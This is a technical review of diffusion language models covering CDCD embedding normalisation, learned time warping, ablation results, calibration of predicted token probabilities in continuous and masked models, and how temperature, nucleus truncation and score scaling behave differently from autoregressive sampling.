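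Cross-entropy training requires the network to tell the true token from all others, which is easier when the embeddings are far apart. Doubling the length of every embedding has the same effect as halving the noise, so training can keep lowering the loss simply by making the embeddings longer. CDCD prevents this by rescaling each embedding to a fixed length before use. With 256 dimensions the length is 16, so that each component has a standard deviation of about 1. Gradients pass through the rescaling step, and the underlying parameters can take any length. Dieleman and colleagues also tried several penalties on embedding size, but rescaling worked best.

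Raising the initial scale of those parameters from 0.001 to 1 worsened AR-NLL from 4.392 to 4.617, even though normalisation removes the scale before the embeddings reach the network. This is probably because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long embedding less than that of a short one, so embeddings that start long turn more slowly.

Normalisation fixes the length of each embedding but not its direction, so, as Le Van Kiem and colleagues note, it does not by itself prevent two tokens from sharing an embedding. Cross-entropy discourages this, perhaps too strongly. In *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) trained 768-dimensional embeddings of fixed length with plain cross-entropy and measured how often the embedding nearest to a noisy state belonged to the wrong token. The error rate at each noise level was almost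 the same as for one-hot vectors, which are all equally far apart. By this measure, the learned embeddings behave much like SSD-LM's, which come from a fixed rule.

Davis and colleagues explain that cross-entropy pushes a token's embedding away from those of tokens it might be confused with, but does not pull the embeddings of related tokens together. Their model used a plain linear noise schedule and wrote poor text, with a generative perplexity above 200 when the text's entropy matched that of real text. They suggest that other embedding models may need carefully chosen noise schedules because their embeddings are spread apart much like one-hot vectors.

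### Time warping

CDCD learns its noise schedule during training, using a method called time warping. At very low noise, the network can identify almost every token from its own noisy embedding. At very high noise, it can at best predict how common each token is, given any clean context. The network learns little at either extreme, so time warping concentrates training on the noise levels in between, where the network's uncertainty changes fastest.

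The method fits an increasing curve, made of up to 100 straight segments, to the cross-entropy loss as a function of the noise level t. The loss stands in for the entropy of the predictions, since the two have the same expected value for a perfect model. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve is a cumulative distribution function F(t). To choose a noise level, the method draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and solves F(t) = u. For example, if the loss rises from 0 to 8 nats over the full range, and from 1 to 3 nats between t = 2 and t = 5, a quarter of the training examples get a noise level between 2 and 5.

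The curve determines which noise levels the model trains on and is fitted to data from those same levels, so the fit could reinforce its own bias. Dieleman and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to levels sampled more often.

The sampler uses the same curve to space its steps. It takes equal steps in u, so each pass of the network should lower the prediction entropy by roughly the same amount. This treats every bit of information as equally important. Dieleman and colleagues tested that assumption by aiming for other rates of decline, but found only minor improvements.

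### What each part contributes

To test these choices, Dieleman and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small model with 8 Transformer layers and 64-token sequences. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for human text. The entropy within a single 64-token text cannot exceed 6 bits (4.2 nats), so the reported entropies must combine tokens from many samples. They are therefore not comparable with the within-text values of about 5.4 nats that other papers report.

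| Version | AR-NLL | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3.389 | 7.179 |
| Base model | 4.392 | 7.237 |
| No time warping | 5.091 | 7.308 |
| Time warping in training only | 5.092 | 7.311 |
| No self-conditioning | 4.781 | 7.224 |
| Self-conditioning in training only | 4.892 | 7.241 |
| Average embedding renormalised | 3.762 | 6.946 |
| Average embedding clamped | 3.881 | 6.770 |

Time warping lowered AR-NLL from 5.091 to 4.392, halving generative perplexity from about 163 to 81. Warping in training gave no gain when sampling used evenly spaced steps in t. This may be because 200 even steps between t = 300 and t = 1 place about 194 above t = 10, leaving only six for the range in which most tokens probably become identifiable.

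When Dieleman and colleagues replaced the learned spacing with a fixed formula from image diffusion, which also concentrates steps at low noise, the same model scored 4.509. That recovers more than four-fifths of the difference between even and learned spacing. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a bad spacing. They did not report a model that used warping only for sampling, so the contribution of warped training remains unclear.

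Lo Cicero Vaina, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2023), in *Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early*, built an open reproduction of CDCD called DDLM, also with 32,000 tokens and 256 dimensions, and found that time warping had much smaller effects. Across nine comparisons, its effect on AR-NLL ranged from a 0.24 improvement to a 0.03 deterioration. When the prompt filled half the sequence, as in the original tests, the largest improvement was 0.05. However, these models had a maximum noise level of 10, because CDCD's value of 300 gave highly repetitive text. The narrower range already excludes most of the noise levels that warping would skip, which could explain the smaller gain. The original code was never public, so DDLM is not an exact copy and does not refute the CDCD result, but it does show that the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the setup.

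DDLM's runs also did not show the steady decline in uncertainty that time warping is meant to produce. Its prediction entropy was close to zero by about step 100 of 200, and no tokens changed after that. The length of the state fell and then rose, which Lo Cicero Vaina and colleagues interpret as a path through the inside of the embedding sphere. This fits because any average of different embeddings of equal length lies inside the sphere, so a prediction lies on the surface only when it puts all its probability on one token.

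Self-conditioning improved AR-NLL from 4.781 to 4.392 with almost no change in entropy. The model has to receive its earlier predictions during sampling, since using self-conditioning only in training gave worse results than not using it at all. Part of the benefit may come from the form of the extra input, which is the average embedding from the previous prediction and has a length of at most 16. At t = 10, the noise in 256 dimensions has a typical length of 160, ten times that of an embedding.

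Davis and colleagues tested this explanation in a 16-dimensional version of Plaid that solved school maths problems by writing short programs. Without self-conditioning, it solved 12.0 per cent of them at its best sampler setting. They then trained a version that also received the average embedding, computed from the noisy state alone by assuming that all tokens were equally likely beforehand. This average adds no information, because the state already determines it, but accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent. Standard self-conditioning reached 28.4 per cent, so a more convenient representation explains only part of the gain. They also argue that self-conditioning exposes the network during training to the kind of undecided states it meets when sampling.

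### Clamping and renormalising the average

Clamping replaces the average with the nearest token embedding, as in Diffusion-LM. In the two-dimensional example, it turns (0.5, 0.3) into Canberra's (1, 0), so the step ends at (1.5, 0.5) and the probabilities of the other cities no longer matter. Renormalising keeps the direction of the average but stretches it to the length of a token embedding, giving about (0.86, 0.51). This removes the short length that indicates uncertainty.

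Renormalising and clamping both make the text more predictable to the scoring model and less varied. Renormalising lowers entropy from 7.237 to 6.946, and clamping lowers it to 6.770. Human text has an entropy of 7.179, so the base model's text is slightly too varied, while text from both alternatives is clearly not varied enough. Their better AR-NLL scores are therefore weak evidence of better text. Dieleman and colleagues left both out after finding informally that models without renormalisation produced better samples once tuned. Li and colleagues, however, found clamping helpful in Diffusion-LM.

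### Reading out the tokens

After the last step, CDCD runs the network once more and takes the most probable token at each position. Choosing the token whose embedding is nearest to the last predicted average works equally well (an AR-NLL of 4.394 against 4.392) and avoids the extra pass.

The sampler never draws a token from the softmax. It follows a deterministic equation, so in the example, all runs that reach (2, 1) at the same noise level and with the same values at all other positions end in the same token. The probability of 0.6 for Canberra therefore describes the corrupted training text, not the share of runs that end in Canberra. If the prediction is exact, Canberra was the original token in 60 per cent of the cases where noise produces this state.

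### Origins and later uses

Dieleman and colleagues first developed score interpolation and time warping for diffusion on the probability simplex. Noise on the simplex often produced outliers, which made a corrupted vector look like the wrong token even at low noise levels. Both methods worked better with Gaussian noise on embeddings. LangFlow, a later language model, also trains with cross-entropy and fits its noise schedule to the loss. According to Le Van Kiem and colleagues, LangFlow replaces CDCD's segmented curve with a smooth one that has only three parameters.

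Score interpolation works for any categorical data. Mueller, Gruber and Fok (2023), in *Continuous Diffusion for Mixed-Type Tabular Data*, use it for tables that combine numbers, such as income, with categories, such as occupation. Their model, CDTD, learns numerical columns by score matching and categorical columns by score interpolation, with Gaussian noise for both. The two losses have different scales, so CDTD divides each categorical loss by the entropy of its column. Without this correction, a column with 1,000 equally common values would start with about ten times the loss of a column with two. CDTD also adapts time warping by learning a separate noise schedule for each column type or each column, since a categorical column with few values may need more noise to hide them. Mueller and colleagues report that CDTD consistently outperformed earlier models for generating tables.

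## Whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated

A softmax returns positive numbers that sum to one even when the network is untrained, so that form alone doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. SSD-LM, TESS and CDCD train with cross-entropy, which is a good reason to trust their probabilities for predicting the original tokens of real text from a noised version. It is a much weaker reason to trust them for what users usually care about, such as whether a finished answer is right.

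### Calibration and its usual measure

A model is calibrated for an event if, among all the cases where it gives the event a probability of q, the event happens in a share q of them. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, measure departures from this ideal with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of correct predictions there:

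$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with a confidence of 0.55, of which 22 are correct. Accuracy in the high-confidence bin is 0.80, which is 0.15 below the confidence, while accuracy in the other bin equals the confidence. The high-confidence bin holds 60 per cent of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

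A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and gets 70 per cent of them right has an ECE of zero. *The Confidence Paradox* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Passing all scores through one increasing function can lower the ECE but does not change the AUROC, because the order stays the same.

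Expected calibration error (ECE) is normally computed only for the top prediction. Nucleus truncation and token bans also depend on the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens, which can be wrong even when the top token's probability is right on average.

### Four events that one probability could describe

Suppose that halfway through a run, the softmax at one position assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.80. That could be the probability of at least four different events, each of which has its own calibration test.

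| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| Canberra was the original token in a real text, before noise | Add noise to held-out text and count how often the original token was Canberra |
| The sampler will output Canberra at this position | Continue many runs from states with the same prediction and count the outcomes |
| The finished answer is correct | Grade finished answers |
| The whole text occurs with the probability obtained by multiplying such numbers | Compare the product with the frequency of the text, or with a bound on its likelihood |

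Even a perfectly trained CDCD model can be calibrated for the original token but badly miscalibrated for the token its sampler produces. For example, with a single position and two equally common tokens embedded at −1 and +1, a state of 0.2 at noise level 1 gives the token at +1 a probability of 0.60. This is calibrated for noised text, since 60 per cent of the noisy values near 0.2 came from that token. But CDCD's sampler follows a deterministic path, and by symmetry no path crosses zero, so every run that passes through 0.2 ends at +1. A random sampler that exactly reversed the noising would end there in 60 per cent of runs. Neither frequency measures whether the resulting sentence is true.

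### The argument from cross-entropy

The case for trusting the softmax during generation has four premises:

1. Cross-entropy on noised text is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.
2. Training gets close to that minimum.
3. The sampler produces states that look like noised real text.
4. The user reads the softmax as the network produced it, with no temperature or guidance applied.

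A suitable loss and successful training are enough for calibration on noised text. The other two premises extend the result to a live run.

The premise about the loss is sound because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. Suppose only Canberra and Sydney are possible, and Canberra is the original token in 80 per cent of cases. Predicting Canberra with probability 0.80 then gives an average loss of 0.50 nats. Raising the prediction to 0.95 lowers the loss slightly when Canberra is right but raises it much more when Canberra is wrong, so the average rises to 0.64. *Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that the optimum gives the true token probabilities when the embeddings and the noising process are fixed and the network has enough capacity. CDCD learns its embeddings along with the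 network, so its optimum keeps changing until the embeddings settle.

Real training stops short of the optimum, and Dieleman and colleagues say CDCD is unlikely to reach it. Still, long training on fresh text should remove any overconfidence that multiplying all the logits by a constant would fix, since a network can easily make that change. Errors that vary with the noise level are harder to rule out. A network could be overconfident on very noisy input and underconfident on cleaner input, and a single average over both would hide the problem. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests computing calibration separately for each corruption level, type of token and decoding iteration.

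Whether the sampler's states resemble noised text depends on the projection. If SSD-LM's predictions at a single position are exact, drawing a token from the full softmax and adding fresh noise gives a state with exactly the distribution of noised real text. But when the prediction is 0.55 for Canberra and 0.45 for Sydney, greedy projection builds every new state from Canberra, so Canberra appears in the network's input more often than it did in training. Nucleus truncation has a milder effect of the same kind. Independent draws at neighbouring positions also create combinations that real text rarely contains.

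Temperature and guidance change the predicted probabilities. If the calibrated probabilities for the original token are 0.80 for Canberra and 0.20 for Sydney, a temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra to about 0.94, which overstates how often Canberra is the original token. The sharpened probabilities may still lead to better text.

### High confidence late in a run

Late in a run, the state already reveals which token the sampler chose, so the network's confidence in that token rises even if the choice was close to a coin toss. The effect is easy to calculate for SSD-LM's vectors of +K and −K. On average, a noisy state built from one token raises that token's log-odds against any other token by

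$$\frac{4\,\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

whatever the value of K. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ this is only 0.04, but it reaches 4 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and 36 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$.

Suppose the context leaves Canberra at 0.55 and Sydney at 0.45, and the sampler draws Sydney. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, a typical new state multiplies Sydney's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, so a perfectly trained network would then give Sydney a probability of about 0.98. On noised real text, 0.98 would be correct, because nearly all such states come from texts that contain Sydney. During generation, however, the evidence for Sydney comes from the sampler's own draw, so the network has received no new information about Australia.

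CDCD doesn't sample tokens, but its state also ends up close to one embedding, and its final softmax mostly indicates which one. A user who wants to know how uncertain the model was about a token therefore has to look at the prediction from before the state settled. Self-conditioning could strengthen this effect, because the earlier prediction it feeds back may already contain the sampler's mistakes.

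### Correct marginals and wrong pairs

Each softmax describes a single position. If a sentence ends in a two-token city name that is "New York" half the time in the training text and "Los Angeles" the other half, a perfect model given pure noise assigns 0.5 each to New and Los at the first position, and 0.5 each to York and Angeles at the second. These are marginal probabilities, meaning that each ignores the token at the other position, and they are perfectly calibrated. But drawing the two tokens independently produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, and multiplying the marginals gives "New York" a probability of 0.25 instead of the true 0.50.

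Diffusion can solve this problem over many steps, because the network takes the noisy states of both positions as input. Suppose the only possible names are New York and Los Angeles. If the state at the first position favours New over Los by 1.0 in log-odds, and the state at the second favours Angeles over York by 0.4, then New York leads by 0.6 overall. A perfect model therefore gives New and York a probability of 0.65 each, and CDCD moves both positions towards the same city. As the noise falls, the lead grows, and sampling ends with a real name.

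SSD-LM's sampling projection draws each position separately, so with these probabilities it would still produce a mixed name about 45 per cent of the time. A later step can correct the mistake. The state built from "New Angeles" contains roughly equal evidence for both cities, so the network's prediction returns to nearly even odds and the sampler draws again. If few steps remain, the mixed name may stay in the output.

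A masked model that reveals both tokens at once cannot revise them later unless its sampler can mask tokens again. If it reveals New first, the next pass can give York a probability of 1. *Discrete Diffusion Models* uses the term "error locking" for cases where a sampler commits to a wrong token early and later passes treat it as reliable context. The paper attributes the problem to miscalibration, but the city example shows that calibrated marginals can cause it too.

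### From token probabilities to the probability of a text

Han and colleagues warn against reading SSD-LM's final training loss of 3.87 nats per token as the logarithm of a perplexity, which would be 48. An autoregressive model predicts each token only from the clean tokens before it, whereas SSD-LM also receives a noisy copy of the tokens it has to predict.

The two-city example shows how this stops the average loss from measuring the probability of the text. The true average negative log-likelihood of the name is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because there are two equally likely names. Given pure noise, a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 at each position, or 1.39 in total, because the loss treats the positions separately. Given a clean state, its loss is zero. If half the training examples are pure noise and half are clean, the average loss is 0.69. If three quarters are pure noise, the average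 rises to 1.04, although the model is the same.

Plaid, an embedding model, also predicts a softmax over tokens and uses it to average their embeddings, but its training objective gives a true bound on likelihood. The bound treats generation as a chain of small random steps. Summing over every chain that leads to a text is infeasible, so a standard inequality for logarithms is used to get an upper limit on the text's negative log probability from only the chains obtained by noising it.

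For each step from noise level t to a lower level s, the limit compares two Gaussians with the same variance. One is centred where the step would go if the true embeddings were known, and the other where it goes with the predicted averages. In CDCD's notation, the divergence between them is

$$\frac12\left(\frac1{s^2}-\frac1{t^2}\right)\lVert e_w-\hat e\rVert^2$$

where $e_w$ stands for the true embeddings of the whole text and $\hat e$ for the predicted averages. Making the steps infinitely small and adding them up gives

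$$-\log p(w)\;\le\; \int \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert e_w-\hat e\rVert^2}{t^3}\,dt \;+\; \text{start} \;+\; \text{readout}$$

The start term measures how far the fully noised text is from the pure noise where sampling begins. The readout term is the loss for identifying the tokens from the last, almost clean state.

The weight of $1/t^3$ follows from the probability model. Training on some noise levels more often changes the precision of the estimated integral, but not the integral itself, as long as the estimate corrects for the sampling rate. SSD-LM's average loss, by contrast, depends on how often each noise level is sampled. The bound also applies to the joint probability of all tokens, even though each prediction gives only marginals, because the positions influence one another through the state at every step. If the averages are exact and the noise range is wide enough, the average value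 of the bound equals the true entropy of the text.

Even an excellent likelihood bound would not show that Plaid's individual token probabilities are calibrated. Apart from the readout term, the bound depends on the softmax only through the average embedding, and different distributions can have the same average embedding.

Multiplying the probabilities of a masked model's tokens as they appear gives the probability of the text only if the model reveals one token per step and its predictions are exact. In that case, the chain rule makes the result hold for any order. Revealing several tokens at once brings back the problem of mixed names. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) instead averages the probabilities from the steps at which tokens were revealed. This average is a score for ranking outputs, not the probability of a text, although the paper describes it as analogous to an autoregressive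 model's likelihood.

### Evidence from continuous models

No known publication measures calibration in SSD-LM, TESS, TESS 2 or CDCD, so the claim that their softmaxes are calibrated on noised text rests on the argument from cross-entropy.

*Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* provides the nearest direct evidence, from tests of predictions on held-out text with artificial corruption. When each token in training was either completely hidden or completely visible, the model could become poorly calibrated on nearly clean input. Adding slightly noisy tokens to training improved calibration on that input. With the same sampler and schedule, the models trained this way also had better MAUVE scores at every number of steps tested, and their generative perplexity was comparable or improved. These results support training on a range of noise levels,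 as SSD-LM, TESS and CDCD already do, but they do not include an error rate for any of those three models.

Neither the entropy results for DDLM nor the confidence plots in TESS 2 show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. In DDLM, Lo Cicero Vaina and colleagues' reproduction of CDCD, near-zero prediction entropy indicated that the tokens were final, but not that they were correct. The TESS 2 plots do not compare the top probability with any outcome.

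The missing calibration test would take little compute because it needs no generated text. Researchers could add noise to held-out sentences at several levels, run the network once on each noised sentence, and compare its predicted probabilities with how often the predicted token matches the original. The test would be harder to repeat on states from the sampler, because those states have no original text to compare against.

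### Evidence from masked models

Masked diffusion models have more calibration measurements, but nearly all of them give each finished answer one confidence score and test whether the answer is correct. Researchers compute this score in different ways. Jiang and Park record each token's probability when the sampler reveals it, before the network can see it, and take the geometric mean. Li, Liu and Zhang run the network once more on the finished text, with every token visible, and take the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities.

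The table gives results for Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two masked models, and for Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive one. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition maths problems. MBPP tests writing short programs, and Countdown tests reaching a target number by arithmetic. All figures are percentages.

| Model | When confidence is read | Task | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
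| Dream-7B | As tokens appear | GSM8K | 76.2 | 10.0 | 86.2 |
| Dream-7B | As tokens appear | MBPP | 57.6 | 29.2 | 86.8 |
| Dream-7B | As tokens appear | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 87.9 |
| Dream-7B | As tokens appear | Countdown | 18.9 | 66.5 | 85.4 |
| LLaDA-8B | On the finished text | GSM8K | 62.9 | 31.2 | 94.1 |
| LLaDA-8B | On the finished text | MATH-500 | 15.6 | 73.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | As tokens appear | GSM8K | 79.8 | 11.7 | 91.5 |
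| Qwen2.5-7B | As tokens appear | MATH-500 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 96.4 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the last column gives the average confidence. On this reading, Dream's average confidence stays between 85 and 88 per cent while its accuracy falls from 76 to 19 per cent. The large differences in ECE between tasks therefore come almost entirely from how difficult the tasks are. Qwen has the same weakness, with an ECE of almost 50 per cent on MATH-500. This is unsurprising, because cross-entropy on text trains neither type of model to estimate whether its answers are correct.

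A model with a poor ECE can still rank its answers well by confidence. On GSM8K, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.611 for Qwen and 0.737 for the autoregressive Llama-3.1-8B. Li, Liu and Zhang divided the log-odds of LLaDA's confidence by a single temperature, fitted on 30 per cent of the problems. On the remaining problems, this reduced the ECE from 31.0 to 12.1 per cent without changing the ranking. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, however, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.533, little better than chance, while Qwen's was 0.850.

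Li, Liu and Zhang suggest that the score reflects whether a text is consistent with itself. In one probe, changing the answer in "23 + 45 = 68" to 72 lowered confidence from 98.8 to 70.6 per cent. Changing Yale's location from New Haven to Boston lowered it only from 89.0 to 85.6 per cent. An arithmetic error contradicts other numbers in the text, whereas a false fact can be consistent with the rest of the text.

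This score should also not be read as a probability because LLaDA's training loss covers only hidden positions, as *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) explains. Nothing trains the softmax at positions where the token is already visible, so the proper-scoring argument does not apply there. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows the effect of training on visible tokens in a test on digits, where 10 per cent of the input was random noise. A model trained only with masks gave clean digits about 8 times as much confidence as corrupted ones. Training that also included random replacements raised the ratio above 10,000. SSD-LM and CDCD compute their loss at every noisy position, including almost clean ones, so their late predictions are at least trained.

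Reading confidence as tokens appear avoids the problem of visible tokens but introduces a selection effect. The usual sampler reveals the positions with the highest scores first. Exact probabilities would stay calibrated under this rule, but when the estimates contain errors, the rule favours positions whose scores are too high. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, note this selection and measured LLaDA in the same way on 400 GSM8K prompts, before and after swapping characters to imitate typing errors:

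| Prompts | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.560 | 0.988 | 0.428 | 0.666 |
| With swapped characters | 0.373 | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.575 |

Even on clean prompts, the ranking score is much worse than the 0.826 that Li, Liu and Zhang found for the same model and benchmark. The two studies sample differently and use different numbers of prompts, but when the measurement was made probably explains part of the difference, since the network can compare each token with everything that follows it only once the text is finished.

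Rescaling the confidence of the noisy runs reduced the ECE from 0.610 to 0.133, but it flattened nearly all the scores to do so, and AUROC stayed at 0.575. Yadav and colleagues raised AUROC to 0.665 by training a small classifier on the network's hidden states, so the network contains information about correctness that its softmax does not show. Generating ten extra answers and checking their agreement raised AUROC further, to 0.842.

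Jiang and Park try to improve the probabilities themselves by averaging the predictions of several slightly perturbed copies of Dream. They then reveal the positions where the averaged distribution has the lowest entropy. At its best-calibrated settings, the method reduced the expected calibration error from 66.5 to 25.7 per cent on Countdown and from 29.2 to 16.3 per cent on MBPP. On GSM8K, however, ordering positions by the entropy of the ordinary softmax already reduced the error from 10.0 to 7.1 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the full method. Dream already solves Sudoku 97.6 per cent of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement on that task.

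Other work looks for signs of uncertainty during a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes scores based on the average entropy of the predictions, the number of passes needed, and how often a predicted token changes. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, tests whether one run can predict the outcome of others. He ran four masked models 20 times on each of 400 questions and measured how early each answer's tokens became fixed.

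Signals from a single run predicted with an AUROC of 0.854 whether other runs would give competing answers, compared with 0.753 using only the model and benchmark. Runs that settled early almost always came from questions where the answers agreed. Slow runs were less informative, because many of them also came from such questions. Agreement did not guarantee correctness, since on some questions all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer.

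## Temperature, nucleus truncation and token penalties

An autoregressive model applies temperature or nucleus truncation to each next-token distribution once, then draws a token that never changes. A diffusion model may compute hundreds of distributions for the same position, and changing one of them changes the network's input at every later step. The same temperature or truncation setting can therefore have a different effect in a diffusion model, or no effect at all.

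### What each control changes

In SSD-LM, temperature and truncation change how likely the projection is to draw each token, and only the drawn token affects the next state. In TESS, temperature cannot affect the projection, because dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. Temperature could matter only through self-conditioning, which uses the full softmax.

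In CDCD, the same edits only change the average embedding, so Dieleman and colleagues call "nucleus sampling" a misnomer for their model. Simplex Diffusion Models draw a clean token from the softmax at every step, so temperature again affects which token is drawn, but the sampler then mixes that token with Dirichlet noise.

That noise matters because lowering the temperature removes only the variety that comes from sampling tokens. At temperature zero, an autoregressive model's next-token distribution is deterministic (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025), so the model gives the same text every time. SSD-LM and Simplex Diffusion Models still give different texts because each step adds fresh noise, and CDCD gets all its variety from the starting noise. *DiLaDiff* (2026) shows the same effect in masked diffusion. An ordinary masked model's entropy fell rapidly as the temperature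 dropped, but a version that also conditions on a continuous latent vector kept its entropy because the vector carries much of the variety.

Masked models can also get variety from the order in which they reveal positions. In *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a separate temperature to loosen the usual rule of revealing the most confident positions first, which makes repeated attempts at a problem more varied. In models that insert tokens, truncation can also affect length. *Beyond Masks* (2026) reports that nucleus truncation at p = 0.9 shortened the texts generated by its insertion-and-deletion model.

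A temperature that suits one design may therefore be useless in another. When Deschenaux and colleagues trained models to generate molecules, the autoregressive model produced the most usable molecules at a temperature of 0.7, while every diffusion model, sampled with 256 steps, did best at 0.1 or below. For open-ended writing, *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) uses temperatures only between 0.8 and 1.5 because diffusion language models tend to become unstable or degenerate outside that range. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) avoids the problem in some comparisons by tuning the temperature for each method and number of steps so that their samples have the same entropy.

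### Top-p and the number of steps in SSD-LM

Han and colleagues tried eight values of p, from 0 to 0.99, with different numbers of steps. For each output length, they list the three settings with the highest MAUVE:

| Output tokens | p | Steps | MAUVE | Perplexity | Texts ending in repetition, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (human perplexity 21.24) | 0.99 | 1,000 | 98.41 | 38.30 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 2,500 | 98.33 | 30.89 | 0.18 |
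| 25 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 98.18 | 33.79 | 0.18 |
| 50 (human perplexity 17.75) | 0.99 | 1,000 | 97.89 | 30.68 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 96.64 | 27.34 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 2,500 | 96.46 | 20.56 | 0.26 |
| 100 (human perplexity 14.83) | 0.95 | 1,000 | 97.67 | 23.38 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2,500 | 97.36 | 21.17 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 97.10 | 26.41 | 0.32 |

At 50 tokens, a smaller p brings perplexity closer to the human value but lowers MAUVE. This trade-off is not consistent, since p = 0.95 beats p = 0.99 on both measures at 100 tokens and 1,000 steps. Most of the MAUVE differences are also small, given that the GPT-2 models' scores in the same tests had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 across random seeds.

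The number of steps has a clearer effect. With p fixed at 0.99, going from 1,000 to 2,500 steps cut perplexity by about a fifth at both 25 and 100 tokens, though slightly more texts ended in repetition. An autoregressive model applies p once per token, whereas SSD-LM applies it again at every step. Extra steps therefore repeat the truncation, but they also give the sampler more chances to fix neighbouring tokens that do not fit together. These results don't show which of the two lowered perplexity, but either way a value of p is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

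### Scaling the score or editing the softmax

CDCD offers a control that has no counterpart in an autoregressive model. Score temperature divides the score by T, so a value below 1 makes the sampler move further at each step:

$$x_s = x_t + \frac1T\Big(1-\frac{s}{t}\Big)(\hat e - x_t)$$

Softmax temperature and nucleus truncation instead change the average $\hat e$ and leave the fraction of the distance alone.

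In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probabilities were 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Perth. An ordinary step went halfway from (2, 1) to the average, (0.5, 0.3), and ended at (1.25, 0.65).

- A score temperature of 0.5 doubles the movement, so the step ends exactly on the average, (0.5, 0.3).
- A softmax temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The average moves towards Canberra, to (0.76, 0.20), and the step ends at (1.38, 0.60).
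- Nucleus truncation at p = 0.8 removes Perth. The average becomes (0.67, 0.33), and the step ends at (1.33, 0.67).

Dieleman and colleagues varied each control separately in their small model with 64-token sequences. They also tried scaling down the initial noise. Each cell gives AR-NLL, then unigram entropy. Without any adjustment, the model scores 4.392 and 7.237, compared with 3.389 and 7.179 for human text.

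| Control | Set to 0.9 | Set to 0.8 | Set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score temperature | 3.838 / 7.028 | 3.379 / 7.010 | 2.830 / 6.558 |
| Initial noise scale | 4.256 / 7.184 | 4.134 / 7.137 | 3.852 / 7.044 |
| Softmax temperature | 4.201 / 7.112 | 4.041 / 6.999 | 3.743 / 6.708 |
| Nucleus p | 4.303 / 7.188 | 4.217 / 7.137 | 3.955 / 6.965 |

The same value has effects of very different strength in different rows, so it is more useful to compare settings with similar entropy. A score temperature of 0.9 gives a lower AR-NLL and a higher entropy than a softmax temperature of 0.8 or a nucleus of 0.5. Dieleman and colleagues conclude that scaling the score or the initial noise gives a strictly better trade-off than editing the token probabilities. They were surprised that score temperature worked well, because it tends to work very poorly for images.

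The advantage of score temperature is small when the text is as varied as human text. Near the human entropy of 7.18, a score temperature of 0.98 gives an AR-NLL of 4.253, compared with 4.294 for a softmax temperature of 0.95 and 4.303 for a nucleus of 0.9. Strong score scaling also makes results less stable. The standard error of AR-NLL over five runs rises from 0.010 at a score temperature of 0.9 to 0.049 at 0.8 and 0.101 at 0.5.

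Score temperature and initial noise scale probably both work by leaving less noise in the state than the network was trained on at the same t. If the average embedding stayed fixed while t fell from 300 to 10, a score temperature of 0.9 would leave 31 per cent less of the starting noise than an ordinary run. Accordingly, the result for a score temperature of 0.9 is close to that for halving the initial noise. Neither directly changes the token probabilities, whereas softmax temperature sharpens them separately at each position, which may favour common words over combinations that fit together.

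A calculation from CDCD's formulas shows that even softmax temperature does not have its usual effect. Take a single position where Canberra has a probability of 0.80 and Sydney 0.20. In an autoregressive model, a temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra's share of the samples to 0.94. In CDCD, with exact predictions, very small steps and a high starting noise level, the share becomes

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{T}\;\Phi^{-1}(p_T)\big)$$

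where $p_T$ is the probability after ordinary sharpening and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $p_T = 0.94$ and T = 0.5, this is only 0.87.

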